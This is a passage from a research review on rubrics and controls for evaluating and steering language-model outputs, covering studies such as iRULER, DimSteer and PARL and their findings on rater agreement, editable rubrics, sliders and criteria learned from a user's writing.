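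EvalGen and Attune both apply one set of criteria to many outputs. Spending ten minutes editing a criterion can be worthwhile when it applies to hundreds of patient records, but a criterion written for a single prompt can improve only one answer. Edits to a single-prompt criterion are also harder to check, because the user has no large set of outputs to test them on. In *Evalet* (2025), by contrast, participants rewrote criteria to correct a judge's mistakes, and the researchers tested the new wording on 100 more outputs for each task. They graded each output three times because the judge's verdicts varied even at its least random setting.

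### Does a checklist help people agree?

If people are unsure of their standards, a shared checklist might at least make their judgments more consistent. Cook and colleagues had people score answers to WildBench requests with and without generated checklists. The checklists raised agreement between raters from 0.194 to 0.256, where 1 is perfect agreement. This was a real improvement, but the raters still disagreed a great deal. They may have accepted the same requirements but differed over how much each one mattered.

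Agreement also doesn't show that the raters are right. In the *RubricBench* experiment, people picked the better answer far less often with generated rubrics than with human-written ones. If a checklist omits the most important requirement, raters who follow it can agree on the wrong answer.

*Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) describes a similar problem with model raters. Improving the written rating guide raised their average agreement from 0.580 to 0.621. But for highly subjective questions, such as how engaging a short story is, a better guide sometimes made them disagree more. The researchers suggest that the original guide may have produced superficial agreement by giving all the raters the same bias. If so, more disagreement on matters of taste might mean that this bias is distorting the ratings less.

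### Editable rubrics and sliders

Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, tested whether people do better with a rubric they can explore. In one experiment, 48 students revised essays with one of three kinds of feedback from GPT-4.1. The first group got an overall score and general comments. The second also saw a rubric with a score for each criterion. The third could click on the rubric to see why the essay had earned a score, why it hadn't earned a higher one, and which edits might raise it. In another experiment, 36 students wrote rubrics from scratch with the same three kinds of feedback, this time on their rubrics. The table gives the average results out of 100, as judged by a model with a rubric.

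| Feedback | Improvement in essay score | Score of finished rubric |
|---|---|---|
| General comments | 16.2 | 78.4 |
| Read-only rubric | 23.8 | 79.7 |
| Interactive rubric | 30.8 | 86.3 |

The interactive version led to the best essays and rubrics, although its essays were not significantly better than those written with the read-only rubric on this measure. Surprisingly, it had no significant effect on participants' sense of control in either experiment. Some of the gain may also reflect GPT-4.1's preferences, since it both suggested edits and judged the results, though two English tutors who graded half of the essays agreed closely with its total scores.

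Six other people used the whole system, writing a rubric, applying it to a text and then revising both. They revised their rubrics about twice on average, and several said they noticed a rubric's flaws when they applied it. The process was also tiring, and one participant said that judging the rubric and the essay together "felt like my brain was splitting in two". The participants had set aside 45 minutes for the task, and someone who wants a quick answer is unlikely to put in that much effort.

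Sliders and switches take less effort. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns phrases in a user's prompt into controls, such as a slider for "funny" or a switch for "add a table". The settings directly change the probabilities of the model's next words, so they work without retraining. Twelve participants tried to reproduce target texts that differed in tone, format, audience and content. They matched an average of 3.61 of four target preferences with the controls and 3.31 with ordinary prompting.

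The participants' choices of control fit the division between taste and correctness. They used about half of their sliders for tone and 64% of their switches for content, such as whether to include references. Sliders accounted for 86% of all adjustments. For simple, well-defined tasks, eight of the twelve participants preferred typing a prompt. Because the targets were fixed in advance, the experiment didn't test what happens when people are still working out what they want.

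*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) tests controls that are new for every prompt. The system has a model write 30 versions of an answer and finds the main ways the model's internal activity differs between them. Another model gives each difference a short label, and the user gets one to three sliders. Moving a slider pushes the first model's internal activity in the corresponding direction while it writes a new draft.

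Sixteen people revised drafts with these sliders and with ordinary prompts. The median effort rating on a seven-point scale was 2 with sliders and 6 with prompts, and the average time per task was 3.2 minutes with sliders and 5.7 with prompts. Participants rated their success about the same with both. All 16 said the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, but 15 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. One participant, who wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable, liked a slider labeled "Dissonance" but said they could not have come up with the idea.

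This is the best evidence that prompt-specific controls can help users, but these controls were very different from a rubric. There were at most three sliders, all about style, and participants could see how each one changed a draft. Participants were divided on whether a slider changed only what its label described. The sliders also may not have needed to be prompt-specific, because "Formality" appeared for both workplace messages and some form of "Vivid" for both descriptive passages. A few fixed sliders for each type of writing might have worked as well, but Mallavarapu and Gu compared theirs only with prompting.

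### Criteria learned from a user's own writing

A system could also infer a user's criteria from their past writing, so that they don't have to set anything. In *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced PARL, which does this for product reviews, Reddit posts and news headlines. A rubric generator reads several of a person's past texts and proposes criteria, and PARL then discards any criterion that too few of those texts satisfy.

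This filter tends to remove criteria that are specific to one prompt. A criterion about the dose of bicarbonate can't hold for everything a person has written, but one about short sentences or dry humor might. The remaining criteria stay the same from prompt to prompt, which a user setting needs to do.

A criterion such as "is written in English" would pass the filter too, while saying almost nothing about the person. PARL therefore trains the generator with GRPO to write criteria that separate a text the person really wrote from several imitations by language models. The central part of the reward is a product with one factor for each imitation:

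∏ 1 / (1 + e^−κ(score of the real text − score of the imitation))

Here κ controls how sharply the reward responds to a difference in scores. If the real text and an imitation score the same, that factor is ½, so three such ties multiply to ⅛. The comparison with imitations turned out to be essential. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded the generator only for criteria that the real text satisfied, it wrote criteria that nearly every review and headline satisfied, including the imitations.

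They then measured how often texts met all of a person's criteria. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the real texts did so than the most successful kind of imitation.

| Generator | Reviews | Reddit posts | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | +0.1 | −0.7 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with PARL | +2.6 | +7.8 | +1.8 |

The untrained generator's criteria couldn't tell a person's own writing from the best imitations, and it produced no valid criteria for between a quarter and half of the users. After training, it produced valid criteria for almost all users, but these still favor the person's own writing by only a small margin, partly because the best imitations came from models trained on this kind of personal writing. For reviews, 93% of the real texts met all the criteria, compared with 23–33% of texts from models not trained on such writing.

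A model judged whether each text met the criteria, and no users took part. How people write also differs from what they want to read. Someone who posts blunt, sarcastic reviews may still want a polite cover letter and a patient explanation of their test results.

### Which compromises have researchers tested?

A developer could group the criteria, which change with each prompt, under fixed headings such as "explanation" and "style". The user would set how much each heading matters, and the system would apply that weight to whichever criteria the generator wrote under it. Giving each heading a fixed share of the score would also make the weights comparable, because "style" would count for, say, 20% whether it had one criterion or five.

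Headings seem to help models a little. *From Structure to Validity* compares criteria organized as a tree of headings with plain lists. With the same number of calls to the generator, the trees covered 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points more of the experts' criteria, depending on which model judged the matches. Judges were also 0.5 to 4.3 points better at identifying which criteria an answer violated when they saw the headings above each one. But when judges used the headings to decide which criteria to check, their accuracy fell, because wrongly skipping a heading meant missing every violation under it. A user who turned off "explanation" could lose the warning about overcorrection in the same way. The headings also varied between prompts, and the researchers didn't test them with users.

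Another compromise is to let users control only a few criteria about taste and keep the rest on. The slider studies come closest to testing this, and their results are promising for writing tasks. In a medical or legal rubric, however, a model would first have to sort the criteria, and if it classified a criterion about dosage as a matter of taste, the user could switch off something essential. None of the slider studies tested this sorting. The findings on criteria drift suggest offering the controls alongside a first draft, as DimSteer does, so that people have something to react to.

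The third option is to start from defaults learned from each user's history and let the user correct them. PARL tests only how well the defaults can be learned. Qiu and colleagues did not show people the criteria learned from their writing, so it isn't known whether people would recognize the criteria as their own or want a model to follow them.
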